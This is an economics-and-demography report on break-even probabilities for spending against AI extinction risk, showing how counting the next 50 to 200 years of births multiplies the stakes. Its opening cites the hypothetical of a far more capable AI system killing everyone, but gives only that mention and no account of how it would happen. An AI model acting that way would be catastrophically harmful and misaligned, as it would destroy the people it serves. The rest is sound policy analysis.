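# Counting the Next Few Generations in Break-Even Estimates of AI Catastrophe Risk

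## What a break-even probability is and why it depends on who is counted

A break-even estimate of catastrophe risk is the lowest probability of a catastrophe at which a measure against it is worth taking. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the catastrophe is usually human extinction. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones described two ways this could happen: someone could use AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or an AI system far more capable than people could kill everyone itself. Possible measures include safety research, regulation and slower development, all of which require spending money or giving up some benefit.

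Nobody can estimate the probability from past frequencies, because humanity has not gone extinct before. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers for their estimates, and the median was 5 or 10 percent depending on the exact question. A break-even estimate makes disagreement about the risk matter less, because someone who puts it at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent can both support a measure that breaks even at 0.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise say that their own risk figures need not be accurate so long as the true risk exceeds some low value.

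The break-even probability depends on how much the catastrophe would destroy, and therefore on whose lives are counted. Most break-even estimates include only people alive today. But extinction would also prevent the births of their future children and grandchildren, and giving those lives weight makes a preventive measure worthwhile at a lower probability.

### Putting a value on small risks

These estimates use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's benefits and costs in money. US presidents have required or encouraged federal agencies to use it since the early 1980s. A policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs, which means the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid.

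When the benefit is a lower risk of death, analysts need to put a dollar value on that reduction. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the usual measure with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, and that sum is called the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and the EPA has proposed dropping the term because it sounds like a price on individuals.

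The evidence comes from ordinary choices, such as buying a smoke detector. Economists can use these choices to work out how much money people will give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

The current official value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. It was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since raised it for inflation and growth in real incomes. Jones uses $10 million, which is easier to calculate with.

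Official use of such figures is less settled than it was. In January 2026 the EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits and to consider only the costs to industry (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). This changes how one agency uses the method in one area of regulation, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

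### The two formulas

A hypothetical town of 2,000 people lies below an old dam. If the dam bursts, the flood will kill everyone in the town. Engineers can strengthen the dam for $2 million, and a statistical life is worth $10 million.

The stakes, meaning the total value lost if the catastrophe happens, are 2,000 × $10 million, or $20 billion. Lowering the chance of a burst by one percentage point is worth one percent of that, $200 million. Lowering it by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $2 million, exactly what the work costs. So the break-even risk reduction is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. In general:

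break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (people counted × value per life)

A calculation for one resident confirms the result. The work costs $1,000 per person and has to lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is again $10 million per life.

This figure is a cut in the risk, and a strengthened dam can still burst. If the work removes half of the risk, the chance of a burst must be at least 2 in 10,000 to begin with for the cut to reach 1 in 10,000. That starting chance is the break-even probability:

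break-even probability = break-even risk reduction ÷ share of the risk removed

If the work removed a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1 in 1,000. If it removed all the risk, the two figures would be the same. These probabilities cover the whole period in which the work protects the town, not a single year.

Engineers can estimate what share of a dam's risk a safety measure would remove, but they mostly cannot do this for AI. Jones lets the share of extinction risk that spending could ever eliminate range from zero to 100%. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely may still reject a measure because it would barely change the odds.

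### Adding people who are not yet born

Suppose the town's families would have 30 children a year, or 3,000 over the next century. If the dam bursts tomorrow, none of them will be born. Valuing each of them at the same $10 million raises the stakes from $20 billion to $50 billion, while the work still costs $2 million. The break-even risk reduction therefore falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. If the work removes half the risk, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,500.

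The stakes have grown by a factor of 2.5 and both thresholds have shrunk by the same factor. This holds for any such factor. Write C for the cost, S for the stakes when only living people count, f for the share of the risk removed, and k for the multiplier, which is the stakes with the added people divided by the stakes without them. The break-even probability is then

C ÷ (f × k × S) = (1/k) × C ÷ (f × S)

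which is the original break-even probability divided by k. The early additions matter most. Going from a multiplier of 1 to 2 takes away half of the original threshold, while going from 3 to 4 takes away only another twelfth of it.

The $10 million summarizes what living people would pay to protect themselves, and people who do not exist yet cannot make such purchases. Using the same figure for them means choosing to give their lives equal weight. Someone who gave them half weight would get a multiplier of 1.75 in the town instead of 2.5. The sum also applies no discount rate, so a child born in ninety years counts as much as one born next year.

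A present-only count leaves out people who will be born before the catastrophe and die in it, and people who will never be born because of it. Counting the first group makes a modest difference if the catastrophe is near. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Adding the other 20 percent, which would go mainly to children born in between, raises the stakes by a factor of only 1.25. A larger multiplier has to come almost entirely from counting the people whose births extinction would prevent.

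### Three assumptions behind the rule

Dividing by k assumes that the catastrophe is extinction, that the cost does not grow with the number of people counted, and that spending is small relative to income.

Extinction matters because it ends all births. If half the town escaped the flood, the births lost would depend on who escaped and how fast the population recovered. If it recovered quickly, the town would lose few births, and the multiplier would be close to 1 even over a full century. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes cases with billions of survivors.

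In the town, the cost stays the same however many generations are counted, because the residents pay the engineers once. Suppose instead that they drained the reservoir for good, and that everyone, living or unborn, lost $1,000 worth of cheap water. Adding 3,000 future people would then multiply both the cost and the stakes by 2.5. An empty reservoir removes all of the risk, so the break-even probability would be 1 in 10,000 however many generations the town counted. Measures that delay a useful technology can work like this, since later generations may lose some of its benefits too.

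The condition on spending comes from the way economists measure the value of a statistical life. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* defines it as a value per unit of risk for small changes in risk, with the example of people who would each pay $900 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, removing a 1-in-10 chance would be worth $900,000 to each of them, more than most people have. With AI, the problem arises even at a 1 percent risk of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, while US output per person is around $85,000 a year, as Jones points out. People could spread the payment over many years, but it would still be a large part of their income.

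Large payments reduce welfare by more than their dollar value suggests, because people give up their least important purchases first and then more important ones. Jones assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. In an illustrative calculation from that assumption, which Jones does not make, the welfare loss is about 1 percent larger than the simple dollar sum implies when people give up 1 percent of their consumption, about 11 percent larger when they give up 10 percent, and twice as large when they give up half. The formulas therefore give a break-even probability that is too low for very expensive measures.

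Even so, for a measure of a given size, making the stakes k times as large divides the break-even probability by k, because the sacrifice is the same no matter who counts as a beneficiary. But it doesn't follow that spending should also be k times as large, because each extra dollar spent reduces welfare by more than the one before.

### Between the living and the trillions

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Without a catastrophe, very roughly another 6.5 billion will be born over the next 50 years, 12 billion over the next 100 and 22 billion over the next 200. If every life has equal weight, including these births multiplies the number of lives at stake by about 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7, respectively. If a measure breaks even at a 1 percent probability of extinction when only people alive today are counted, it breaks even at about 0.4 percent when the next century of births is included.

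Counting all future people gives a much lower break-even probability. As Jones notes, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasize that trillions of people could live in the future. Counting just one trillion, about 120 times the present population, would lower the same 1 percent threshold to less than 0.01 percent.

Shulman and Thornley think an argument of this kind proves too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley prefer to base policy on the interests of the living, plus whatever the living are willing to pay out of moral concern for future generations.

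Counting people over the next century or two is a middle position between counting only those alive today and counting everyone into the far future. Many people care whether their children and grandchildren get to live, and a present-only count gives no weight to those not yet born. Many would also refuse to make almost unlimited sacrifices for trillions of strangers in the far future, and a century-or-two count, with its multiplier of two to four, does not require such sacrifices.

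## How many people the next generations add

People who want to include the next few generations can either count by generation, adding only children and grandchildren, or count by date, adding everyone born within 50, 100 or 200 years. Counting by generation is closer to how people think about their own families, but generations overlap in time, which makes it easy to count the same person twice.

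### Counting by generation

Demographers measure fertility as the average number of children a woman has over her lifetime. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) gives the current world figure as 2.3, and the level that keeps a population's size constant as 2.1. That level is slightly above two because some children die before they become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born.

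Every child has two parents, so a count of descendants per person has to count each child as half for each parent. At a fertility rate of 2.1, the average person has 1.05 children by this count. Each of those has 1.05 children, which makes 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10, grandchildren.

| Fertility rate | Children per person | Grandchildren per person | Great-grandchildren per person |
|---|---|---|---|
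| 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Without halving, the higher rate would give 2.1 children and 4.4 grandchildren, because each grandchild would be counted four times, once for each grandparent.

At a fertility rate of 2.1, each generation is as large as the last or slightly larger, so a person's total number of descendants grows with every generation counted. At 1.5, each generation is three quarters the size of the one before, so a person's descendants across all future generations add up to 0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 3.

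Multiplying the figures in the table by the number of people alive counts some people twice, because most 60-year-olds have already had their children, and those children are among today's 8.2 billion people. At a fertility rate of 2.1, this method gives 8.6 billion children and 9.0 billion grandchildren, and a multiplier of 3.15, which is too high.

A simplified population shows the size of the error. Suppose a country has 80 million people, one million at each age from 0 to 79, and everyone has children at exactly 30 and dies at 80. Only the 30 million people under 30 have children still to come. At 1.05 each, they will have 31.5 million children, who will later have 33.1 million of their own. These 64.6 million people raise the total from 80 million to 144.6 million, a multiplier of 1.81. At a fertility rate of 1.5, the correct multiplier is 1.49, while the careless method gives 2.31.

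The 31.5 million already include older people's unborn grandchildren, so these don't need to be added separately. For example, a 45-year-old's future grandchildren are counted as the future children of their 15-year-old child.

A cutoff by generation also falls at different times for different people. A baby born in 2060 could be the child of someone who is 5 today and the great-grandchild of someone who is 65. If the count stops at grandchildren, it includes the baby for the younger person but not for the older one. A count for the whole population has to classify each baby by their closest ancestor alive today, which gives about the same result as a count by date. In the simplified country, the unborn children arrive over the next 30 years and the unborn grandchildren over the 30 years after that.

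### Counting by date of birth

The UN's *World Population Prospects* is the standard source for population projections by date. The latest edition (United Nations, 2024) projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) puts the peak in 2084. The UN usually publishes a new edition every two years, but it had not replaced this one by late 2026.

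The projected rise of 2.1 billion is not the number of people to add, because most babies replace people who die. For the world as a whole, migration cancels out, so

births = population growth + deaths

The UN projects 132.5 million births and 63.6 million deaths for 2026, which leaves growth of 68.9 million. Counting only the growth would miss nearly half of the births. Late in the century it would miss all of them, because the population will be shrinking slightly even though well over 100 million babies will be born each year.

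*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) cites the UN's estimate that births peaked in 2014, about seventy years before the expected peak in population. Births should fall only slowly over the next few decades, because the many children born in recent years will soon have children themselves. The UN expects a fertility rate of about 1.8 by 2100. Most women who give birth in 2100 will have been born around 2070, and at that rate they will have roughly an eighth fewer children than they would need to replace their generation. That puts births in 2100 at about 110 million.

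The table below is calculated from these rounded inputs and does not reproduce the UN's year-by-year series. The calculation starts with 8.2 billion people in 2025 and uses 132 million births a year until 2050. Births then fall in a straight line to 110 million a year in 2100 and 100 million in 2125, and stay there.

| Period | Average births per year | Total births since the start of 2025 | Multiplier at the end of the period |
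|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2049 (25 years) | 132 million | 3.3 billion | 1.4 |
| 2050–2074 (50 years) | 127 million | 6.5 billion | 1.8 |
| 2075–2099 (75 years) | 116 million | 9.4 billion | 2.1 |
| 2100–2124 (100 years) | 105 million | 12.0 billion | 2.5 |
| 2125–2224 (200 years) | 100 million | 22.0 billion | 3.7 |

Each multiplier is the 8.2 billion people alive plus the births, divided by 8.2 billion. For 100 years, that is 20.2 ÷ 8.2.

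With the table's inputs, the formula for births gives about 7.65 billion from 2025 to 2084. Deaths provide a rough check on that total. The UN projects that the population will grow by about 2.1 billion over those 60 years, which implies about 5.55 billion deaths, or 92 million a year. Deaths start at 64 million a year, and when the population peaks they must equal births, which the table puts at about 117 million. If deaths rise steadily between those two figures, they average 90 million a year. The gap between the two averages is less than 2 percent of births.

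The estimate of births in 2100 has only a small effect on the multiplier. If births that year were 100 million instead of 110 million, and births in 2125 were also 10 million lower, the total for the century would fall by about half a billion and the multiplier would fall from 2.46 to 2.40.

With the same inputs, births over the next 30 years, roughly the unborn children of people now alive, come to about 4 billion and give a multiplier of 1.5. Adding births over the following 30 years, roughly their grandchildren, brings the total to 7.7 billion and the multiplier to 1.9. Counting children and grandchildren therefore adds slightly less than one person for each person alive, whereas the careless method added more than two.

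### If fertility falls faster

The UN's projections have come down repeatedly. Our World in Data notes that the 2019 edition projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, and that the 2022 edition was the first to project a peak this century. The 2024 projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN's projection from a decade earlier. John Wilmoth, the head of the UN's population division, puts the chance of a peak this century at about 80 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

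Other forecasters expect a smaller population than the UN does. In the best-known alternative, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020) at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) projected that the population would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion in 2100. Their figure for 2100 was about 2 billion below the UN's when the study appeared. The gap has since narrowed to 1.4 billion because the UN lowered its projection.

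Total population is a poor guide to births, but the IHME study also projects the number of children under five, which is a better one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections* reports that this number falls from 681 million in 2017 to 401 million in 2100. Dividing by five gives roughly 136 million births a year in 2017 and 80 million in 2100. If births fall in a straight line between those figures and stay on that line after 2100, there will be 5.7 billion over 50 years and 9.7 billion over 100. The multipliers are then 1.7 and 2.2, compared with 1.8 and 2.5 on the UN's projections.

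The disagreement is mainly about countries where fertility is already low. The IHME's director, Christopher Murray, told AFP that the UN assumes fertility in these countries will recover to an average of about 1.8 children per woman. Murray's team expects women with more education and access to contraception to average fewer than 1.5.

So far the evidence favors the lower figure. Spears and colleagues looked at 27 countries where the average number of lifetime births among women born since 1950 had fallen below 1.9. The average has not since returned to 2 in any of these countries. Spears and colleagues also cite research showing that government programs to encourage births have generally done little to raise lifetime fertility.

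In a more recent projection, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect an even lower population peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that world fertility may have dropped to 2.2 births per woman or below in 2026, and they find that it is still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting floor in any of them.

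The births formula can turn this into a multiplier. The UN's figures imply about 2.4 billion deaths between 2025 and 2056. Adding population growth of 0.8 billion gives 3.2 billion births, compared with 4.1 billion on the path used for the table. At the population peak, births would equal deaths, at around 90 million a year. If births then fell by 1 percent a year (this report's illustrative assumption), there would be about 7.6 billion births over the 100 years, and the multiplier would be 1.9.

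Not every new projection is lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects that the population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, later than the UN projects.

| Projection | Peak population | Births over 100 years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 10.3 billion in 2084 | 12.0 billion | 2.5 |
| IHME | 9.7 billion in 2064 | 9.7 billion | 2.2 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and co-author | 9.0 billion in 2056 | 7.6 billion | 1.9 |

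Using the lowest multiplier in the table instead of the highest raises a break-even probability by about 27 percent. That is small compared with the disagreement about the risk itself, on which informed people differ by a factor of ten or more. The UN's path is a reasonable base because it is the standard one, but the UN has a history of revising it downward, so the true multiplier for a century is more likely to be below 2.5 than above it.

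### Extending the count to 200 years

The UN's projections stop at 2100, so they cover less than half of a 200-year period. Extending the count requires an assumption about fertility in the 22nd century.

In a population of constant size, yearly births equal the population divided by life expectancy. For example, ten billion people with a life expectancy of 100 have 100 million births a year. The last row of the births table is based on roughly this kind of future, in which the population stops shrinking early in the 22nd century.

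One of the longest-range forecasts gives some support to that. Raftery and Ševčíková, who describe the statistical method behind the UN's projections in *Probabilistic population forecasting* (2023), have extended it to 2300 with the help of expert judgment. They find that the world population will probably stabilize in the 22nd century and decline in the 23rd (Fields Institute, *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections*). Their middle estimate for 2300 is 7.5 billion people, with a likely range of 2 billion to 26 billion (Nater 2023, *Between 2 and 26 billion?*).

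A newer study projects an earlier start to the decline. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (IIASA, 2026) describes projections by Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls by 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, to 4.2 billion. KC's other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people in 2300. The highest projection for that year is 16 times the lowest, compared with only 1.6 times in 2100.

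Spears and colleagues projected the population under several long-run fertility rates, without saying which is likely. They used the UN's country projections to 2100, then moved each country's fertility rate by 3 percent every five years toward the chosen long-run rate, while life expectancy rose to 100. At a long-run rate of 1.66, the US rate in 2020, the population falls steeply for centuries. At 1.2, the present average for East Asia, only about 10 million babies are born in 2280.

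In other scenarios, fertility later recovers to the replacement level. If the recovery begins in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, the population could settle at 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen. If fertility was 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 percent smaller.

These results allow estimates of births over 200 years on several paths. All the calculations below start from the table's figure of 9.4 billion births up to 2100.

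| Path after 2100 | Births over 200 years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Births level off at 100 million a year from 2125 | 22 billion | 3.7 |
| Fertility recovers from 2125, and births settle at 80 million a year by 2160 | 20 billion | 3.5 |
| Fertility stays at 1.66, and births shrink by 0.7 percent a year from 2125 | 19 billion | 3.3 |
| Fertility falls to 1.2, and births shrink steadily to 10 million a year in 2280 | 16 billion | 3.0 |

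The 80 million in the second row is a population of 8 billion divided by a life expectancy of 100.

The multipliers differ much less than the populations in 2300 do. Twelve billion of the 22 billion births in the first row occur before 2125, while the population paths are still nearly the same, and much of the later difference arises only near the end of the period. A recovery in 2175 would come too late to change the 200-year total much.

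The figure of 22 billion births, with its multiplier of 3.7, depends on the population stabilizing fairly soon. If low fertility lasts, the multiplier would be about 3.3, which makes the break-even probability for a 200-year count about a tenth higher.

The choice of path matters far more when counting everyone who will ever live. Spears and colleagues calculate that if fertility stays low indefinitely, only about 26 billion more people will ever be born, compared with the 120 billion born so far. The multiplier for all future generations would then be just 4.2, not much more than for the next 200 years. Estimates of trillions of future people depend on fertility eventually returning to replacement level, or on some other source of growth, such as much later expansion. If fertility does recover, the number of births has no natural limit, and the total again depends mainly on the length of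 the horizon.

Longer lives make little difference to any of these totals. Spears and colleagues tried a life expectancy of 120 instead of 100 and found only a small effect on long-run population, partly because most of the extra years come after childbearing age. Longer lives would matter more in a count of life-years, which gives more weight to people who live longer.

### National multipliers

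National governments usually give most weight to their own residents, and for them the multiplier depends heavily on the local birth rate. If yearly births stay at their present level, it is

multiplier = 1 + (births per year ÷ population) × number of years

The table applies this to three countries, using UN figures for births in 2026. The populations are rounded estimates for the same year, and the US figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau.

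| Country | Population | Births per year | Multiplier, 50 years | Multiplier, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 52 million | 0.25 million | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| United States | 343 million | 3.7 million | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Nigeria | 243 million | 7.7 million | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Nigeria has about seven times as many births per person as South Korea. If a measure breaks even at a 1 percent probability when only living residents count, also counting people born over the next century would lower that threshold to about 0.24 percent in Nigeria and about 0.7 percent in South Korea.

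Births will not stay constant in any of these countries. South Korea's figures are almost certainly too high. The United Nations classes its fertility as "ultra-low", meaning fewer than 1.4 children per woman, and the IHME study projects that its population will fall by at least half by 2100. At a fertility rate of 1.0, each generation is half the size of the one before it. If South Korean births halved every 30 years, the multiplier for a century would be only 1.2. Counting the next three generations would then change a South Korean estimate by less than a fifth.

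Nigeria's multiplier is probably somewhat too high as well. Average fertility in Africa is almost 4 children per woman, and according to Our World in Data the UN expects it to drop below 3 by 2050 and approach 2 by the end of the century. If Nigerian births fell steadily to 5 million a year by 2125, the century multiplier would be 3.6. Forecasts for Nigeria have been especially unstable. In 2012 the UN projected 914 million Nigerians in 2100, and in 2024 it projected 477 million. The IHME study projects almost 800 million, although its projection for the world is lower than the UN's.

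Migration complicates the estimate for the United States. The UN projects 3.7 million births and 3.1 million deaths there in 2026, a modest surplus, and deaths will rise as the population ages. Its projection of 421 million people by 2100 therefore requires a large number of immigrants. US births include the children these immigrants have in the country, but not the immigrants themselves. If the government counted everyone who will live in the country, including immigrants, it would get a higher multiplier than 2.1. Adding up such estimates for all countries would count migrants twice, so a global estimate has to use world births.

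### People born before the catastrophe and people it prevents

The figures in the births table are for a catastrophe at the start of 2025. If it happens later, it will kill the people in the table who have already been born, and the rest will never be born. On some views the two groups have different moral standing, because people born before the catastrophe will exist whether or not anyone prevents it.

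For catastrophes in the near future, the first group is fairly small, so Shulman and Thornley's 80 percent estimate for 2035 gives a multiplier of only 1.25. Thornley (2022) had earlier combined a projection of the US population by age with life-expectancy statistics in *Calculating expected American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2033*. He found a share of 79 percent for people alive in 2023, which gives a multiplier of 1.27.

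Newcomers make up a smaller share of people than of life-years. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 6.45 percent of Americans alive in 2025 will die of other causes by 2035, which leaves about 321 million. About 37 million children will be born in the meantime, so they will make up roughly a tenth of the people a catastrophe could kill. They account for about a fifth of the life-years because a small child has around twice as many years left as the average American born before 2025.

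Both estimates leave out prevented births, which far outnumber the victims born after 2025 if extinction comes soon. The following calculation shows this for the world through the end of 2124. It uses the births table and the UN's population projections, and assumes that about 4 percent of people born after 2025 die of other causes before the catastrophe.

| Year of extinction | People alive in 2025 whom it kills | People born since 2025 whom it kills | Births it prevents by the end of 2124 | Multiplier, victims only | Multiplier, victims and prevented births |
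|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.2 billion | none | 12.0 billion | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2035 | 7.6 billion | 1.3 billion | 10.7 billion | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 2075 | 4.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 5.5 billion | 2.6 | 3.9 |

If extinction happens in 2035, counting the victims born since 2025 raises the stakes by less than a fifth. Counting prevented births adds eight times as many people as counting those victims does. If extinction happens in 2075, people born since 2025 make up most of the victims and outnumber the births prevented over the following 50 years.

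The last column rises with time because the present-only count shrinks faster than the total. About half of the people alive in 2025 will have died of other causes by 2075, so extinction that year could not kill them. The total number of people at stake by the end of 2124 falls more slowly, from 20.2 billion to 15.7 billion. The multipliers of 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 need almost no adjustment for a risk concentrated in the next ten or fifteen years, but they are too low for a risk that lies mostly in the second half of the century. For such a late risk, even someone who gives no weight to prevented births would have to more than double the present-only stakes to include everyone the catastrophe would kill.

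## Lives, life-years and the value of a newborn's life

The multipliers of 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 count each person once, whether that person is 90 years old today or will be born in 2120. Counting life-years instead gives more weight to people not yet born, because people alive today have already lived part of their lives.

### From lives to life-years

Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He subtracts the world's median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounds the result. A newborn can expect about 75 years. Life expectancy at birth was 73.3 years in 2024 and is projected to be about 77.4 in 2054, according to UN figures quoted in Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again*.

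The 8.2 billion people alive therefore have about 328 billion life-years ahead of them. The table adds 75 years for each birth.

| Horizon | Births | Added life-years | Total life-years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 6.5 billion | 488 billion | 816 billion | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 12 billion | 900 billion | 1,228 billion | 3.7 |
| 200 years | 22 billion | 1,650 billion | 1,978 billion | 6.0 |

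Each added person counts for 75 ÷ 40, or about 1.9, times as much as an average living person.

Bostrom's subtraction gives a somewhat low figure. Deaths in childhood and youth lower life expectancy at birth, but a 30-year-old has already survived those years. GeoRank, a data site that uses the UN's life tables, gives a 30-year-old another 48 years, while subtracting 30 from 73 gives 43.

A rough average for the whole population also requires remaining life expectancy at other ages. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, report that Americans can expect to live another 77 years at birth, 58 at age 20, 39 at age 40, 22 at age 60 and about 12 at age 75. These figures imply about 48 years at age 30, which matches the world figure, so the American numbers are close enough for a check.

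| Age | Approximate share of world population | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 33% | 67 |
| 20–39 | 30% | 48 |
| 40–59 | 22% | 30 |
| 60 and over | 15% | 15 |

The weighted average is about 45 years. Shulman and Thornley's estimate for the United States implies a similar average, though Americans are older on average than the rest of the world. They estimate that a catastrophe in 2033 would put 14.6 billion American life-years at stake, or about 41 for each of roughly 355 million people.

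But 75 years is probably too low for the newborns, since life expectancy is still rising. With 45 years for the living and 80 for people born over the coming decades, the multipliers are 2.4, 3.6 and 5.8. The two errors nearly cancel, so the round figures of 2.5, 3.7 and 6 are good enough. They would not hold under radical life extension, which could give living people almost as many years ahead as newborns.

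### Two meanings of a 100-year horizon

"Counting the next 100 years" can mean counting the whole lives of everyone born by the end of 2124, or only the years people live before that date. A child born in 2120 adds 75 life-years on the first reading and about 5 on the second.

The table above uses whole lives. The next one counts only years before 2125, assuming for simplicity that everyone lives exactly 75 years.

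| Born | Births | Average years lived before 2125 | Life-years before 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2049 | 3.3 billion | 75 | 248 billion |
| 2050–2074 | 3.2 billion | 62.5 | 200 billion |
| 2075–2099 | 2.9 billion | 37.5 | 109 billion |
| 2100–2124 | 2.6 billion | 12.5 | 33 billion |
| Total | 12.0 billion | | 590 billion |

Adding the 328 billion life-years of people alive today gives a total of 918 billion and a multiplier of 2.8. The multiplier for whole lives is higher, at 3.7, because it also includes the 310 billion life-years that people born before 2125 would live after that date.

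Population projections provide a check on the figure of 918 billion life-years, because the number of life-years lived in a century is the average population times 100. The UN's projection implies an average population of about 9.8 billion, or 980 billion life-years, which is 7 percent more. Assuming that living people have 45 years left instead of 40 closes most of the gap and makes the multiplier 2.6.

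The choice matters most for short horizons. If the count includes all the remaining years of people alive today but only the years that people born later live before the horizon, the multiplier is 1.5 for 50 years and 5.2 for 200. The 50-year figure is lower than the 1.8 from counting people, because those born in the next 50 years will have lived only about 25 years on average by then, fewer than people alive today have left.

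Someone who cares about their grandchildren will usually want to count whole lives, because it would be strange to care about a grandchild born in 2070 but disregard everything that happens to them after the age of 54. Stopping the count at 2125 makes more sense for someone who thinks nobody can predict anything useful about the world after that date, including whether people will still be alive.

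### What money values imply about age

Break-even estimates usually express the stakes in money, and US agencies generally use one value of a statistical life for all ages. If every life is valued at $10 million, a newborn counts the same as a 90-year-old, and the multiplier for 100 years is 2.5.

An analyst could instead value every life-year equally. If $10 million is right for a person with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000 and a newborn's 75 years are worth $18.75 million. This leaves the present-only stakes unchanged but raises the multiplier to 3.7. Jones similarly values a newborn's life at twice an average adult's when he adds a future generation to his model.

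The two rules cannot both be right at every age. The value per life-year is the value per life divided by the years remaining, so if the value per life stays the same, the value per life-year must rise as people grow older. Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, finds that the choice of rule can change the calculated value of a brief reduction in risk for a newborn or an 80-year-old, relative to its value for a 40-year-old, by up to a factor of three.

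The evidence from wages fits neither rule. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the value of a statistical life is $6.1 million at age 18, peaks at $14.3 million at 46 and falls to $9.4 million at 62. If every life-year had the same value, the value of a statistical life would be highest at birth and fall every year after. The value per life-year also varies with age in the wage data, peaking at $686,000 at age 54, compared with an average of $516,000.

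These figures are a poor guide to how much a newborn's life matters. They follow roughly the same path as income over a lifetime, and an 18-year-old may demand little extra pay for a dangerous job because they need the money. The data also exclude children, who do not take such jobs. Kniesner and Viscusi note that extending the curve down to early childhood would give values close to zero, and they see no empirical basis for doing so.

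### Whether people value children's lives more

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by studying how much parents spend on their children's safety. The estimates in Kniesner and Viscusi's review show little agreement. One study of child car seats implied a value of $1.4 million per child, while another implied $6.4 million to $11.5 million, within the range that the same study found for adults' use of seat belts. Car purchases implied similar values for adults and children, but bicycle helmet purchases implied a lower value for children.

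Surveys more often find that people value children's lives more highly than adults'. *High Values to Reduce Children's Risks*, from Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, summarizes a review in which the value for a child was 0.6 to 2.9 times the value for an adult, with most estimates above 1.5. But the answers can be hard to interpret. In one French survey, parents valued a reduction in their child's risk 2.6 times as much as the same reduction in their own, and a reduction for other adults in the household 2.5 times as much. Most of the extra value they placed on reducing their child's risk may therefore have applied to anyone other than themselves.

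The US Consumer Product Safety Commission acted on the survey evidence in 2024, when it issued guidance that included an alternative calculation valuing the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult value. In February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and returned to a single value for all ages. The commission gave several reasons in its notice (Federal Register 2026), including that the doubling rested on only four survey studies and that the value assigned to a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate an even larger drop, of 75 percent, between the commission's value for a 17-year-old and the wage-based value for an 18-year-old.

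Lower values for older people have fared no better. In a 2003 analysis of air pollution, the EPA cut the value it placed on the lives of people over 65 by 37 percent, but it abandoned the approach because of public outcry.

### Which value to use for a newborn

The best argument for valuing life-years equally is that preventing a death does more for someone who would live another 75 years than for someone who would live another five. Kniesner and Viscusi acknowledge this reasoning but prefer a single value of life for all ages, partly for fairness. Scaling the value by the years remaining would put a 75-year-old's life at $3.6 million and make many environmental rules look much less worthwhile, because they mainly protect older people.

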